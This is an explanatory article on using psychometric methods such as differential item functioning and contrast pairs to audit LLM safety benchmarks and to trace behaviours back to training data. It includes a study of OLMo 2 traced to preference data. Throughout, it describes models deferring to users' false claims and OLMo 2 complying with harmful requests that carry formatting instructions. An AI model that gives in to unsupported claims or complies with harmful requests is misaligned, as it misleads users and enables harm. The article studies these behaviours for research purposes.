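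Test designers often convert the odds ratio α to Δ = −2.35 ln α, which is negative when the question favours the reference group. By convention, an absolute value of Δ below 1 is negligible, and one of 1.5 or more is large. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these limits into probabilities. If half of the reference group at a given ability level answers correctly, about 39% of the focal group at that level does so when Δ = −1, and about 35% when Δ = −1.5.

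Briggs's statistics tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* applies the method to a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 8, 54.6% of the male students and 47.0% of the female students answered correctly. More than half of this gap remained after matching students on total score, but the resulting Δ of −0.51 still counts as negligible. On question 20, 27.8% of the male students and 16.4% of the female students answered correctly, and Δ was −1.45, close to the threshold for a large effect.

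DIF alone does not make a question unfair. Cichrová and colleagues point out that a question with DIF measures something besides the main ability, and that designers may want to keep it if the test is meant to measure that too. The Mantel–Haenszel method can miss a question that favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability, because the two effects cancel out.

### An audit of HarmBench

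Stewart, Botter and colleagues (October 2026) used these methods in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain how language models scored on HELM Safety, a safety benchmark with a public leaderboard. Four of its five datasets seemed to measure such a tendency. But on three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had scores that varied enough to analyse.

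The data covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests set inside a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two language models had rated the safety of each reply, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top rating.

If one tendency explains the results, one ability score for each model should predict its passes and failures about as well as several scores do. Stewart and colleagues fitted different versions of item response theory to 80% of the results and predicted the remaining 20%, repeating this for five random splits. They measured prediction error by log-loss, where lower is better.

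| Ability scores for each model | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One | 0.470 |
| One, with an allowance for lucky passes | 0.322 |
| Between two and ten, with no categories set in advance | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three, for direct, scenario and copyright requests | 0.258 |
| Seven, for subjects such as cybercrime and harassment | 0.255 |

Using one score gave clearly worse predictions than using three or seven. Stewart and colleagues preferred three, which did almost as well as seven with fewer parameters, but the results don't establish the true number. The scores for direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.785 with each other, but only at 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright score. They suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model has memorised it. After they removed the copyright items, separate scores for direct and scenario requests still predicted better than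 one score (0.278 against 0.293), so copyright wasn't the whole explanation.

They then looked for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability, and simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF to learn how large an effect chance could produce. Using one overall score to measure ability, they flagged 13 of the 398 items. When they matched the models separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests, they flagged only 1. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 items with the overall score and 2 with separate matching.

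A single score can produce such flags. Suppose one developer's models pass 90 copyright items and 150 others, while another developer's models pass 50 copyright items and 190 others. Every model totals 240, so they all count as equally able, but the two groups will differ on individual copyright items. If the researchers match the models on copyright items alone, that difference counts as a difference in ability, and the flags disappear.

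In the same example, the fall from 13 to 1 does not prove that the developers' models behave alike. The separate scores come from the items under test, so matching on them can hide a real difference between developers, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. Matching on the seven subjects also left 2 cybercrime items flagged, or 4 with logistic regression, which flagged 1 more item on misinformation.

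The groups were small, and models from one developer share training methods, so their scores are not independent. This may have inflated the number of flags. The results also depend on the two judges and the strict pass mark. They come from one release of one leaderboard, which scores HarmBench differently from the benchmark's original method.

An investigator who used HarmBench items to probe for compliance with harmful requests would face the same problem. A quarter of her probes would ask for copyrighted text, and the documents that influenced those replies might be books and song lyrics that the model had memorised. She would do better to rank the documents separately for each type of request.

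### Translated questions

DIF can also show whether two versions of a question are interchangeable. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested just over 100 language models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated benchmarks. They used MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in seven languages. For each translated question, they checked whether its difficulty differed from that of the English version by more than the general difficulty of the language would explain.

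On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU questions showed significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rates, at 63% for MGSM (tied with Telugu) and 69% for Global MMLU. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty corresponded to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, or about 38 points for questions with significant DIF.

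These rates depend on how Dhar and colleagues separated the difficulty of a question from that of the language. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as the baseline and tested the rest, so the tested questions were already the less stable ones. If translation made every question harder by the same amount, the method would treat the increase as a property of the language.

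Rewriting probe examples to remove the effect of their wording, as Grosse and colleagues did by translating queries, can also change how hard the examples are for the model. If the ranking then changes, the different wording isn't necessarily the cause.

### Treating probe examples as test questions

Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of influence scores, so the adaptation below is an untested proposal. It treats training documents as test-takers and probe examples as questions. A document "passes" a probe example if it is in the top tenth of that example's ranking. Every probe example then has the same overall pass rate, so the analysis compares only which documents pass.

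Suppose the investigator suspects that one of her fifty insults favours documents with swear words. She makes profane documents the reference group and clean documents the focal group. She uses each document's average score from the other 49 insults as its ability. She takes 100 profane and 100 clean documents from each of two bands of this average. More than a tenth of these documents pass, because the documents in both bands score fairly well on the other insults.

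| Average score from the other 49 insults | Profane documents (pass/fail) | Clean documents (pass/fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Low band | 30/70 | 10/90 |
| High band | 80/20 | 60/40 |

The top of the odds ratio is (30 × 90)/200 + (80 × 40)/200 = 29.5, and the bottom is (70 × 10)/200 + (20 × 60)/200 = 9.5. So α = 29.5/9.5 = 3.1, and Δ = −2.35 ln 3.1 ≈ −2.7, a large effect on the usual scale. Among documents with equal scores on the other 49 insults, a profane document has about three times the odds of passing of a clean one.

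She should read the insult. If it is the only one that contains a swear word, the swearing is probably the reason. Whether that is a fault depends on how she defined the behaviour. She should also check whether the profane documents have something else in common, such as angrier customers.

Counting passes discards information, because a document that just misses the top tenth counts the same as one at the very bottom. With enough documents, she could use the scores directly:

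score on this insult = b₀ + b₁ × average score on the others + b₂ × profane + b₃ × (average score on the others × profane)

Here "profane" is 1 for documents with swear words and 0 for the rest. If b₃ is close to zero, b₂ is the advantage of profane documents at every average score. Otherwise, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as the average score rises, and the odds ratio might not show this change.

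Both methods work only for features that the investigator thinks of testing. To find others, she could group probe examples that rank the documents in similar ways, then read each group to see what its members share. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly mapped 5,761 benchmark questions using results from 1,348 language models, placing questions close together if the same models tended to do well on them. The 250 questions from a navigation task formed two separate clusters, one with the 145 questions whose answer was "No" and one with the 105 whose answer was "Yes". Two-choice probe questions, like those Panda and colleagues used for Joe Biden, could cluster by answer in the same way.

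### How many documents are enough?

The invented table contains 400 documents, which gives α a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 5.1. With 40 documents in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.7 to 15, so the insult might not favour profane documents at all. The investigator has 100,000 conversations, but perhaps only a few dozen of them contain swearing and also score well on her other insults.

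Like models from one developer, her documents may also be less independent than they look. If one support agent wrote 60 of the 200 profane conversations, the insult may just match that agent's phrasing. Counting agents instead of conversations, or repeating the analysis without the most frequent agent, would show how much the result depends on one person.

Some insults will look biased by chance. If she tests all fifty at the usual 5% level, she should expect two or three false alarms even if none is biased. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, the testing organisation ACT's study of the Mantel–Haenszel method, warns that when only about 5% of questions are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be false. With very large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so she should also look at the size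 of Δ. But a strict rule can miss real problems. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule used by the testing company ETS to identify large DIF often detected few of the affected questions, even in large samples.

### When the other probes are biased too

The DIF analysis tests each insult against the others, which makes it partly circular. Leaving the tested insult out of the average helps, but the remaining 49 may share a fault. If most of them contain swear words, profane documents will have inflated averages. A polite sneer will then seem to favour clean documents, and the investigator may discard one of her few good examples.

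Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, use five questions to show why the data cannot settle which ones are biased. To apply this to probes, suppose three polite insults treat profane and clean documents alike, while two insults with swear words favour profane documents by 0.6 and 0.8 on a log-odds scale. The true values are (0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). If the investigator assumes that the last insult is fair and measures the others against it, she gets (−0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0), and all three polite insults seem to favour clean documents. Both accounts predict the same passes and failures, because the second also assumes that profane documents are 0.8 more contemptuous.

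An anchor is a question that test designers assume is fair and use as the standard for the others. Without an anchor they trust, designers have to assume something about how common bias is. One option is to choose the bias estimates with the smallest total size, which amounts to treating the median question as fair. In the example, the median is 0, so the investigator would recover the true values. If three of the five insults had contained swear words, the median would have been one of those three, and she would have concluded that the two polite insults were the biased ones.

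Designers also use purification, which removes the flagged questions from the matching score and repeats the analysis until it flags the same questions each time. Zwick concludes that this improves detection when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can make it worse when the biases balance out. Purification also fails if the questions left in the score are biased. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF without known anchors as an open problem.

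The difference between two probes does not depend on an anchor. In both accounts, the last insult favours profane documents by 0.8 more than each polite one does. The investigator can therefore establish that her insults with swearing and her polite insults differ in how strongly they favour profane documents, and then use her definition of contempt to decide which kind to keep.

If all fifty insults contain swear words and favour profane documents equally, even this comparison can't reveal the bias. Every difference between probes is zero, and the profane documents look more contemptuous. When every question on a test is biased against a group, scores from that test can't be used to distinguish the bias from a real difference in ability, which Briggs calls the fundamental problem of DIF analysis.

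To detect a fault that all the probe examples share, the investigator needs a measure that doesn't depend on them. She could ask people to rate the contempt in a sample of documents, ignoring the swearing. If all fifty insults still gave profane documents much higher scores than clean documents with the same contempt rating, she would have reason to suspect the whole set.

The ratings are an imperfect anchor because they describe what a document contains, while an influence score estimates how it affects the model. Kowal and colleagues found that wrong solutions to mathematics problems could make a model more evil, although nothing in the text looked evil. People would rate such a document zero for contempt even if it had helped make the chatbot contemptuous.

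## How is a probe set built to target one disposition?

No statistic computed within a probe set can reveal a fault that all its examples share, so the investigator has to keep such faults out while she builds it. She can work in this order:

1. Define the disposition and list what does not count.
2. List rival explanations for the same replies.
3. Plan how many examples to write for each combination of topic, format, length and tone.
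4. Write contrast pairs, in which the two examples are as alike as possible except in the disposition.
5. Use replies that the model itself produces.
6. Confirm that the model shows the behaviour.
7. Screen out examples that a rival explanation covers.
8. Choose the readout.
9. Set aside a separately built test set.

Suppose the insulting chatbot also gives in to customers who are wrong. If a customer asks which spreadsheet function adds up a column, it correctly answers SUM. But if the customer adds "I think it's COUNT", the chatbot answers COUNT. The investigator wants to know which conversations it learned this from.

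### What counts as deferring?

Researchers usually call this behaviour sycophancy, but the word is too broad for a probe set. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call sycophancy a "fragmented construct". Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated agreement with a user's false claim from praise such as "You are brilliant". They found a different activation direction for each, and steering a model along one direction barely changed the other behaviour.

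Even agreement may not be a single disposition. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that carry a user's opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named a wrong answer at the start or only after the model had replied. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four, and some of the other heads seemed to suppress the original answer. Different mechanisms could still have the same source in the training data, but the investigator should trace the two kinds of pressure separately until she knows whether they do.

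She could define deference as giving a wrong answer that the user has asserted without support, when the chatbot would otherwise have answered correctly. This excludes flattery, bare pushback, ignorance and changing an answer because of good evidence. It also excludes opinions and advice, where there is no correct answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a rating scale for those cases.

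A reply that changes from correct to uncertain needs its own rule. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) records this change separately because the model has dropped the right answer without agreeing with the user. The study does count a change from uncertain to wrong, which the definition above leaves out.

### Controls for the rival explanations

The chatbot might answer COUNT because it is bad at facts, or because it repeats any answer that appears in the prompt. To separate these habits from deference, let M be the false answer's lead over the true one after a given prompt:

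M(prompt) = log p(COUNT | prompt) − log p(SUM | prompt)

In one hypothetical training conversation, an agent gets facts wrong. In a second, an agent repeats answers from text the customer pasted in. In a third, an agent abandons a correct answer because the customer insists. The table shows how much each conversation would change four possible readouts if it shifted the chatbot's log-odds by 0.3 wherever its lesson applies.

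| Readout | Wrong facts | Repeating pasted answers | Giving in to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(user claims COUNT) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| M(user claims COUNT) − M(no claim) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| M(user claims COUNT) − M(third party claims COUNT) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Agreement when the user is wrong − agreement when the user is right | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The first readout compares a false reply with a true one, so it responds to anything that makes the chatbot less accurate. Subtracting the same comparison for a prompt without the user's claim removes the effect of general falsehood, because the conversation with wrong facts favours COUNT equally in both prompts. The effect of copying remains, because the word COUNT appears only in the prompt with the claim.

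A claim from an irrelevant third party puts the word in both prompts. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses wordings such as "I saw another person answer this question, and they picked" followed by the answer. M(no claim) is subtracted from both terms, so it cancels out of the final readout, but the investigator still needs the prompt with no claim to check that the chatbot knows the answer.

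The control in the last row, where the user is right, allows the same reply, "Yes, that's right", in both cases, but it cancels the effect of agreement, which the investigator wants to trace, and keeps the effect of falsehood. The conversation about giving in makes the chatbot agree more in both cases, so its effect cancels out. The conversation with wrong facts makes agreement with COUNT more likely by 0.3 and agreement with SUM less likely by 0.3, for a difference of 0.6.

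Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, build their sycophancy data this way, placing the same agreement after a true claim and after a false one. The data suit their purpose of training classifiers to detect agreement with false claims, but would fail as a readout for tracing deference. Chen and colleagues object on similar grounds to an earlier search for the components behind sycophancy. They think it probably found components for truthfulness, because it contrasted correct with incorrect opinions.

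Contrasting all agreement with all disagreement has a different fault, because it can also capture agreement that is justified. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, made a direction from such a contrast and used it to steer a Llama model away from agreement. The model's agreement fell by 89% on topics where it had agreed with two opposite opinions, and by 14% on correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. An attribution based on the same contrast could trace sycophancy to conversations in which agents rightly tell customers that they are correct.

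### Does the third-party control remove too much?

Another person's claim adds a word to the prompt, but it is also weak evidence about the answer. Shapira and colleagues gave four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer attributed to various sources. Neutral third parties swayed the models less often than users did, while experts and textbooks swayed them far more than users did. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference.

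Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference to users is largely a general tendency to revise answers in response to claims and to give unsupported claims too much weight. If so, the third-party control subtracts much of this behaviour along with the copying. Suppose M is −3.0 with no claim, −1.0 with a third party's claim and 0.5 with the user's. The user's claim raises M by 3.5, but the readout traces only the 1.5 by which it exceeds the third party's effect.

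The right control depends on how the company defines the disposition. If it wants to know why customers in particular can talk the chatbot out of correct answers, the third-party control works. If it wants a chatbot that resists unsupported claims from anybody, a better control would mention the answer without asserting it, as in "My last question was about COUNT". Comparing the probes with that control removes the effect of copying a mentioned answer and keeps the effect of the claim.

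The investigator could also remove the shared word from the user's claim. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe each wrong answer without using the words in it, so that hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The importance of individual early heads when the answer was described correlated at 0.86 with their importance when it was named, so deference in the models they studied evidently involved more than copying.

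Shapira and colleagues found that changing the kind of example changed most of the parameters their method selected. They used gradients on 512 examples of deference to choose 1,000 parameters whose removal should suppress it, then chose another 1,000 using 512 examples in which reliable sources made the claims. About a third of the parameters appeared in both selections, compared with 70% to 85% when they only drew new examples of deference.

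### Plan the content before writing it

Before writing a test, educational testers draw up a blueprint, a table that sets how many questions each topic and skill will get. Shapira and colleagues did something similar with their 512 examples, balancing them across two question collections, two kinds of pressure, two conversation formats and several wordings.

For the chatbot, the investigator could cross five topics, two formats (a claim in the first message or after the chatbot has answered), two lengths and three tones. That makes 60 combinations, and four examples of each would give her 240. Crossing the features prevents accidental links between them, such as all the angry customers writing long messages about refunds. It also lets her split the set by any feature later and compare the rankings. Crossing cannot remove a feature that appears in every combination, so she needs the contrast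 pairs for that.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give a method for writing such pairs. An expert lists the phenomena that a test is meant to cover, then makes small edits to existing examples, changing the correct answer but keeping their other quirks. They did this for ten datasets and found that about 1,000 good examples took roughly a week of one person's work. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples than on the originals, so they had been able to succeed on the original tests by using simpler rules. For deference, the edit should change who makes the claim and keep the question, the claimed answer and the tone the same.

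Even a small edit can leave clues to which version of an example is which. Wu and Wei made false statements by swapping a single name or term, but a classifier given only one statement at a time could often identify the false ones about people's given names from their spelling (AUROC 0.85). In another dataset, they tracked words that kept appearing on one side of the pairs and used them on the other side in later pairs. The investigator can check whether word frequencies distinguish her probes from her controls. She should leave the words that attribute the claim out of this check, since those have to differ, but vary them across probes so that no single phrase such as "I think" marks every probe.

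### Are hand-built pairs natural enough?

A carefully matched pair can consist of two replies that the model would never write. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed this problem in English–German translation models. They tested the implausible hypothesis that these models overuse the vague noun *Ding* ("thing"), which they very rarely do. Each pair contained a translation and a copy in which *Ding* replaced a random noun. A small model trained to imitate a larger one gave the *Ding* version a higher probability in 5.3% of pairs based on human translations, but in only 1.3% of pairs based on machine translations.

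Vamvas and Sennrich also measured how far the pairs were from the model's own writing. They compared the average log-probability per token of the model's own translation with that of the preferred version in each pair. For the small model, the gap was 2.5 with human text and 0.7 with machine text. The investigator can calculate the same gap for her probe replies. If the gap is large, the gradients may mostly reflect how the chatbot handles unfamiliar prose.

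It is safer to let the chatbot answer each prompt many times and take one reply in which it defers and one in which it does not. If it never produces one of the two, she can create the missing reply by editing the other as little as possible. However, natural replies differ in length and wording, so the pairs match less closely, and there may be fewer pairs. One of Vamvas and Sennrich's test sets shrank from 3,404 pairs to 635, partly because they dropped machine translations they could not check automatically. Attribution can also work less well with the model's own replies, as it did in the DATE-LM benchmark.

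Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model to choose or write contrast sets, because the examples will then reflect that model's quirks. This is good advice for a benchmark that compares many models, but an attribution concerns one model, and its quirks are part of what the investigator wants to explain. She can still follow the advice by planning the topics and controls before she looks at any replies.

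### Confirm the behaviour, then screen

Before calculating any gradients, the investigator should measure how often the chatbot defers on her prompts. If it almost never does, a readout on an invented reply would trace behaviour the chatbot rarely shows. She also needs the rate for each control, because the third-party readout makes little sense if both kinds of claim sway the chatbot equally.

Chen and colleagues used the model's answers to screen 2,476 multiple-choice questions. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly unaided, still answered correctly after they swapped the options' letters or texts, and switched to at least one wrong option when the user endorsed it. The first condition excludes questions the model can't answer, and the swaps exclude questions where it has only memorized a letter. Buchan made a similar check for matters of opinion by testing both a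 claim and its reverse. His model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually disagreed with the reverse, so it had a stable preference and wasn't just following the user.

Some prompts also pass a screen by chance. If the chatbot defers on a prompt in three of its first ten replies, the true rate may be much lower, so the investigator should sample fresh replies for the prompts that pass. She should also count how many prompts remain in each part of the content plan. If 50 of the 60 combinations end up empty, the set no longer follows the balanced plan. After these checks, she can compute the screening statistics for document scores, such as the correlation of each example with the rest.

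### What subtraction costs

The readout M(user claims COUNT) − M(third party claims COUNT) removes two rival explanations, but it also removes much of the stable variation between documents. Psychologists have a formula for the reliability of a difference between two equally variable scores:

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If both sets of document scores have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, their difference has a total variance of 2 − 2r. If the noise in the two sets is independent, the stable part of that variance is the sum of the two reliabilities minus 2r. Dividing the stable part by the total gives the formula.

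Suppose the scores from the user prompts and the third-party prompts each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6. The difference between the two scores then has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. With a correlation of 0.7 it would be only 0.33, so a more closely matched control can produce a noisier ranking. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the investigator would need four times as many pairs to raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

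The control is still necessary. A ranking with a reliability of 0.8 is no use if it mostly measures falsehood or copying. The formula can also underestimate reliability for matched pairs, because some of the noise comes from the question both examples share and cancels in the subtraction. The investigator can check this by subtracting within each pair, splitting the pairs into two halves, and correlating the rankings from each half.

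Her test set should differ from the probes in more than its questions. Shapira and colleagues tested their choice of parameters on new questions from the same collections, questions from a collection they had not used, unfamiliar wordings, and different kinds of pressure, such as a user who gives a reason for the wrong answer. Ideally, someone who has not seen the probes should write the chatbot's test prompts from the definition alone.

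### A real example from OLMo 2

Goodfire's study of OLMo 2, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026), followed many of these steps. During preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the 7-billion-parameter model began to comply with some harmful requests, but only when they came with a formatting instruction.

Each of the plan's 20 categories of harm had 20 subcategories of 20 prompts, which varied in length, tone and degree of harm. Xiao and Aranguri tested the model before and after preference training, with and without the formatting instruction, and sampled 100 replies to each prompt in each of these four conditions. GPT-5-mini scored the roughly 3.2 million replies for toxicity.

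They kept a request only if the later model's replies with the instruction scored above zero and the other three sets of replies all scored zero. Only 150 requests (1.9%) passed. For each one, they subtracted the average activations on the earlier model's refusal from those on the later model's harmful reply, then averaged the 150 differences to get a direction. They ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected replies matched this direction.

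The strict screen made the examples precise by excluding requests that the earlier model already answered harmfully, so the replies show behaviour that appeared during preference training. It also excluded requests that the later model answered harmfully without the instruction. But the direction is the difference between complying and refusing, with no subtraction of replies to the same requests without the instruction, so it could represent compliance in general.

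Xiao and Aranguri checked this by steering the earlier model along the direction. It became much more likely to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly more likely to comply with those without one. This supports the narrower reading, although the requests without the instruction may have triggered a refusal too strong for the same steering to overcome. The formatting instruction may also have mattered little for finding the data, since the filtering did not improve significantly when a language model that ranked the training pairs by toxicity was also told to consider how well the replies followed instructions.

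Only 150 examples survived the screen, so at least 250 of the 400 subcategories had none left. The set also cannot represent cases where preference training only increased harmful compliance, or where the model complied without a formatting instruction. When Goodfire analysed ordinary user prompts, it found clusters that contained harmful requests both with and without such instructions. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire later traced harmful compliance in newer OLMo versions to other preference data. Those models complied with dangerous requests presented as fiction or hypothetical scenarios, which probes selected for formatting instructions might miss.

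Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in the 30,000 highest-ranked training pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 78%, compared with 63% for removing those pairs, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. A gradient method based on the same 150 prompts was less effective with that many pairs, so the choice of prompts does not explain the difference. When the fewest pairs were removed, however, the gradient method and the language-model judge were more effective than the direction.

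### Average or best match?

Averaging 150 examples keeps what they share but can lose the different forms a behaviour takes. Suppose two probe examples point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average points halfway between them. Document A, at (1, 0), matches the first example perfectly but has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the average. Document B, at (1, 1), matches the average perfectly but has a similarity of only 0.71 with each example. Ranking by similarity to the average puts B first, while ranking by the best match with any single example puts A first.

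Xiao and Aranguri compared the average direction with the best match to any of the 150 examples when they looked for the source of the bad training pairs. Twenty language models had written the replies. The researchers ranked the pairs using these two methods and two versions of a language-model judge. For each ranking, they picked the four models whose preferred replies were most over-represented in the top 3,000 pairs. Each method picked a different set of four, so an investigator using only one could have blamed the wrong models. Removing the set chosen by best match worked best, which suggests that the average had lost some forms of the behaviour. However, best-match scoring is more easily skewed by the accidental wording of a single example.

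The 84% reduction from removing four models is not directly comparable with the 63% reduction from removing 30,000 individual pairs. Removing the models meant dropping every pair in which either reply came from one of the four. That would be about 37% of the data if the 20 models had contributed equally, whereas the 30,000 pairs were 8%.

### How separate was the test?

The evaluation used 120 requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. People wrote these requests, whereas a language model wrote the probes, but the two share a format because Xiao and Aranguri searched the collection for harmful requests with an added instruction, typically in brackets. GPT-5-mini both screened the probes and scored the results, so any consistent errors in its judgments would affect both. The researchers also used the same 120 requests in the steering check to choose which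 layer of the model to take the direction from, so the final test was not fully independent of that choice.

Goodfire also tested the filtered models with two more varied instructions per request and found the same general trends, but on only 10 requests. It used a separate set of more natural prompts to confirm that preference training had introduced the behaviour, but reports no results for the filtered models on that set. The evidence for the 63% reduction therefore comes almost entirely from requests in the same format as the probes.

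## How can one check that the right behaviour was traced?

The investigator has now used a carefully built probe set to rank her 100,000 conversations. Before retraining the chatbot without the top-ranked conversations, she can run a check that needs only a few more rankings.

### Two behaviours in two formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call every psychological test a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend partly on the trait and partly on how the test measures it. A researcher needs at least two traits and at least two methods to separate these influences.

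For the chatbot, the traits could be contempt and deference, and the methods could be two probe formats, one where the chatbot chooses between two replies and one where it writes a full reply. The investigator builds a probe set for each of the four combinations, ranks the documents with each set and correlates the rankings. These are invented results, with the reliability of each ranking in brackets.

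| | Contempt, A/B | Deference, A/B | Contempt, full reply | Deference, full reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt, A/B | (0.85) | | | |
| Deference, A/B | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Contempt, full reply | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Deference, full reply | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | (0.85) |

The two contempt rankings, which use probes in different formats, correlate at only 0.35, while rankings for different behaviours in the same format correlate at 0.70, so the attribution is mostly tracing the format. Perhaps both A/B sets favour quiz-like conversations in which an agent answers with a letter.

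We can model each ranking as the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four sets, one for the behaviour, one for the format, and a remainder. Rankings that share neither behaviour nor format correlate at 0.30, so the common part makes up 0.30 of the variance. Sharing the behaviour raises the correlation by 0.05 and sharing the format raises it by 0.40, so the format accounts for eight times as much variance as the behaviour.

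The correlation of 0.35 is half the correlation of 0.70, and noise doesn't explain the gap, since correcting for the reliabilities gives 0.41 and 0.82. In isolation, 0.35 would not look bad. According to *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), two psychological measures of the same thing typically correlate above 0.50 if they use the same method and above 0.30 if they use different methods.

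Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this comparison. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but at only 0.10 to 0.16 with word-association tests of the same traits. Anyone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest.

If the two contempt rankings disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither format measures contempt, only one of them does, or contempt is not a single disposition. The investigator can't tell from the table which is right. She also can't tell whether the probes distinguish contempt from anything except deference, so she might add a behaviour more similar to contempt, such as bluntness. She should be wary of using a questionnaire as one of the formats, because *An LLM-Native Psychometric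 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' answers about themselves did not match their behaviour.

A good table does not prove validity. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment with nine symptoms and five protocols, reports a correlation of 0.738 between scores for the same symptom under different protocols, and 0.309 between scores for different symptoms under the same protocol. It also warns that these figures do not independently confirm construct validity. For the chatbot, if the contempt probes in both formats contained swear words that the deference probes lacked, the table would look excellent even though the attribution traced profanity.

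### Remove the documents and retrain

Correlating rankings cannot show that any document affects the chatbot. For that, the investigator deletes the top-ranked documents, retrains the model and tests it.

She should compare the result with a model retrained after deleting the same number of random documents, not just with the original chatbot. One reason, given in *LoRIF* (2026), is that deleting documents also shortens training if the number of passes over the data is fixed, and shorter training alone can change the model. *LoRIF* tests attribution methods by deleting data from a small language model's training set. The size of the deletion also matters, since *LoRIF* could not tell two methods apart when it deleted only the top 128 examples.

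Each retrained model needs three tests, written separately from the probes, that measure the target behaviour, a neighbouring behaviour and general ability. If all three scores fall, deleting the training examples has probably just damaged the model. The invented results below include a fourth test in the same A/B format as the probes.

| Deleted before retraining | Chooses the contemptuous option (A/B test) | Insults per 100 new chats | Gives in to wrong customers | Correct refund answers |
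|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 8 | 30% | 90% |
| 2,000 random documents | 59% | 8 | 30% | 90% |
| Top 2,000 from A/B probes | 35% | 8 | 29% | 89% |
| Top 2,000 from better probes | 52% | 2 | 28% | 89% |

The A/B test can make it seem that the A/B probes found the source of the contempt when they didn't. Suppose the contemptuous reply was usually option A in both the probes and the test. The top-ranked documents could then be conversations that teach the chatbot to answer "A". Deleting them would improve its score by making it choose A less often, but it would still insult real customers as often as before, because they don't offer it two options.

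In psychology, criterion contamination occurs when the measure used to check a test shares content with the test. Goodfire's evaluation of OLMo 2 was open to a similar problem because it shared a format with its probes.

The investigator also needs enough test chats. With 100 chats per model, a difference of 8 insults versus 2 has a standard error of about 3, so 1,000 chats per model would be safer. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the insult rate varies when the data stays the same.

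### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee published a large test of this kind, and most of the deletions failed. They started with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had been pretrained on general text and then "mid-trained" on data concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data that OLMo's developers used to turn the model into an assistant. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

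They chose seven behaviours that had become more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

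For each behaviour, they wrote 100 questions and had a language model score the replies against a rubric. They ranked the training examples separately with EK-FAC, an activation classifier, a language-model judge and a method based on how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations. They deleted the top 10% of each ranking, and later the top 25%, then retrained the model and compared it with one trained after deleting the same number of random examples.

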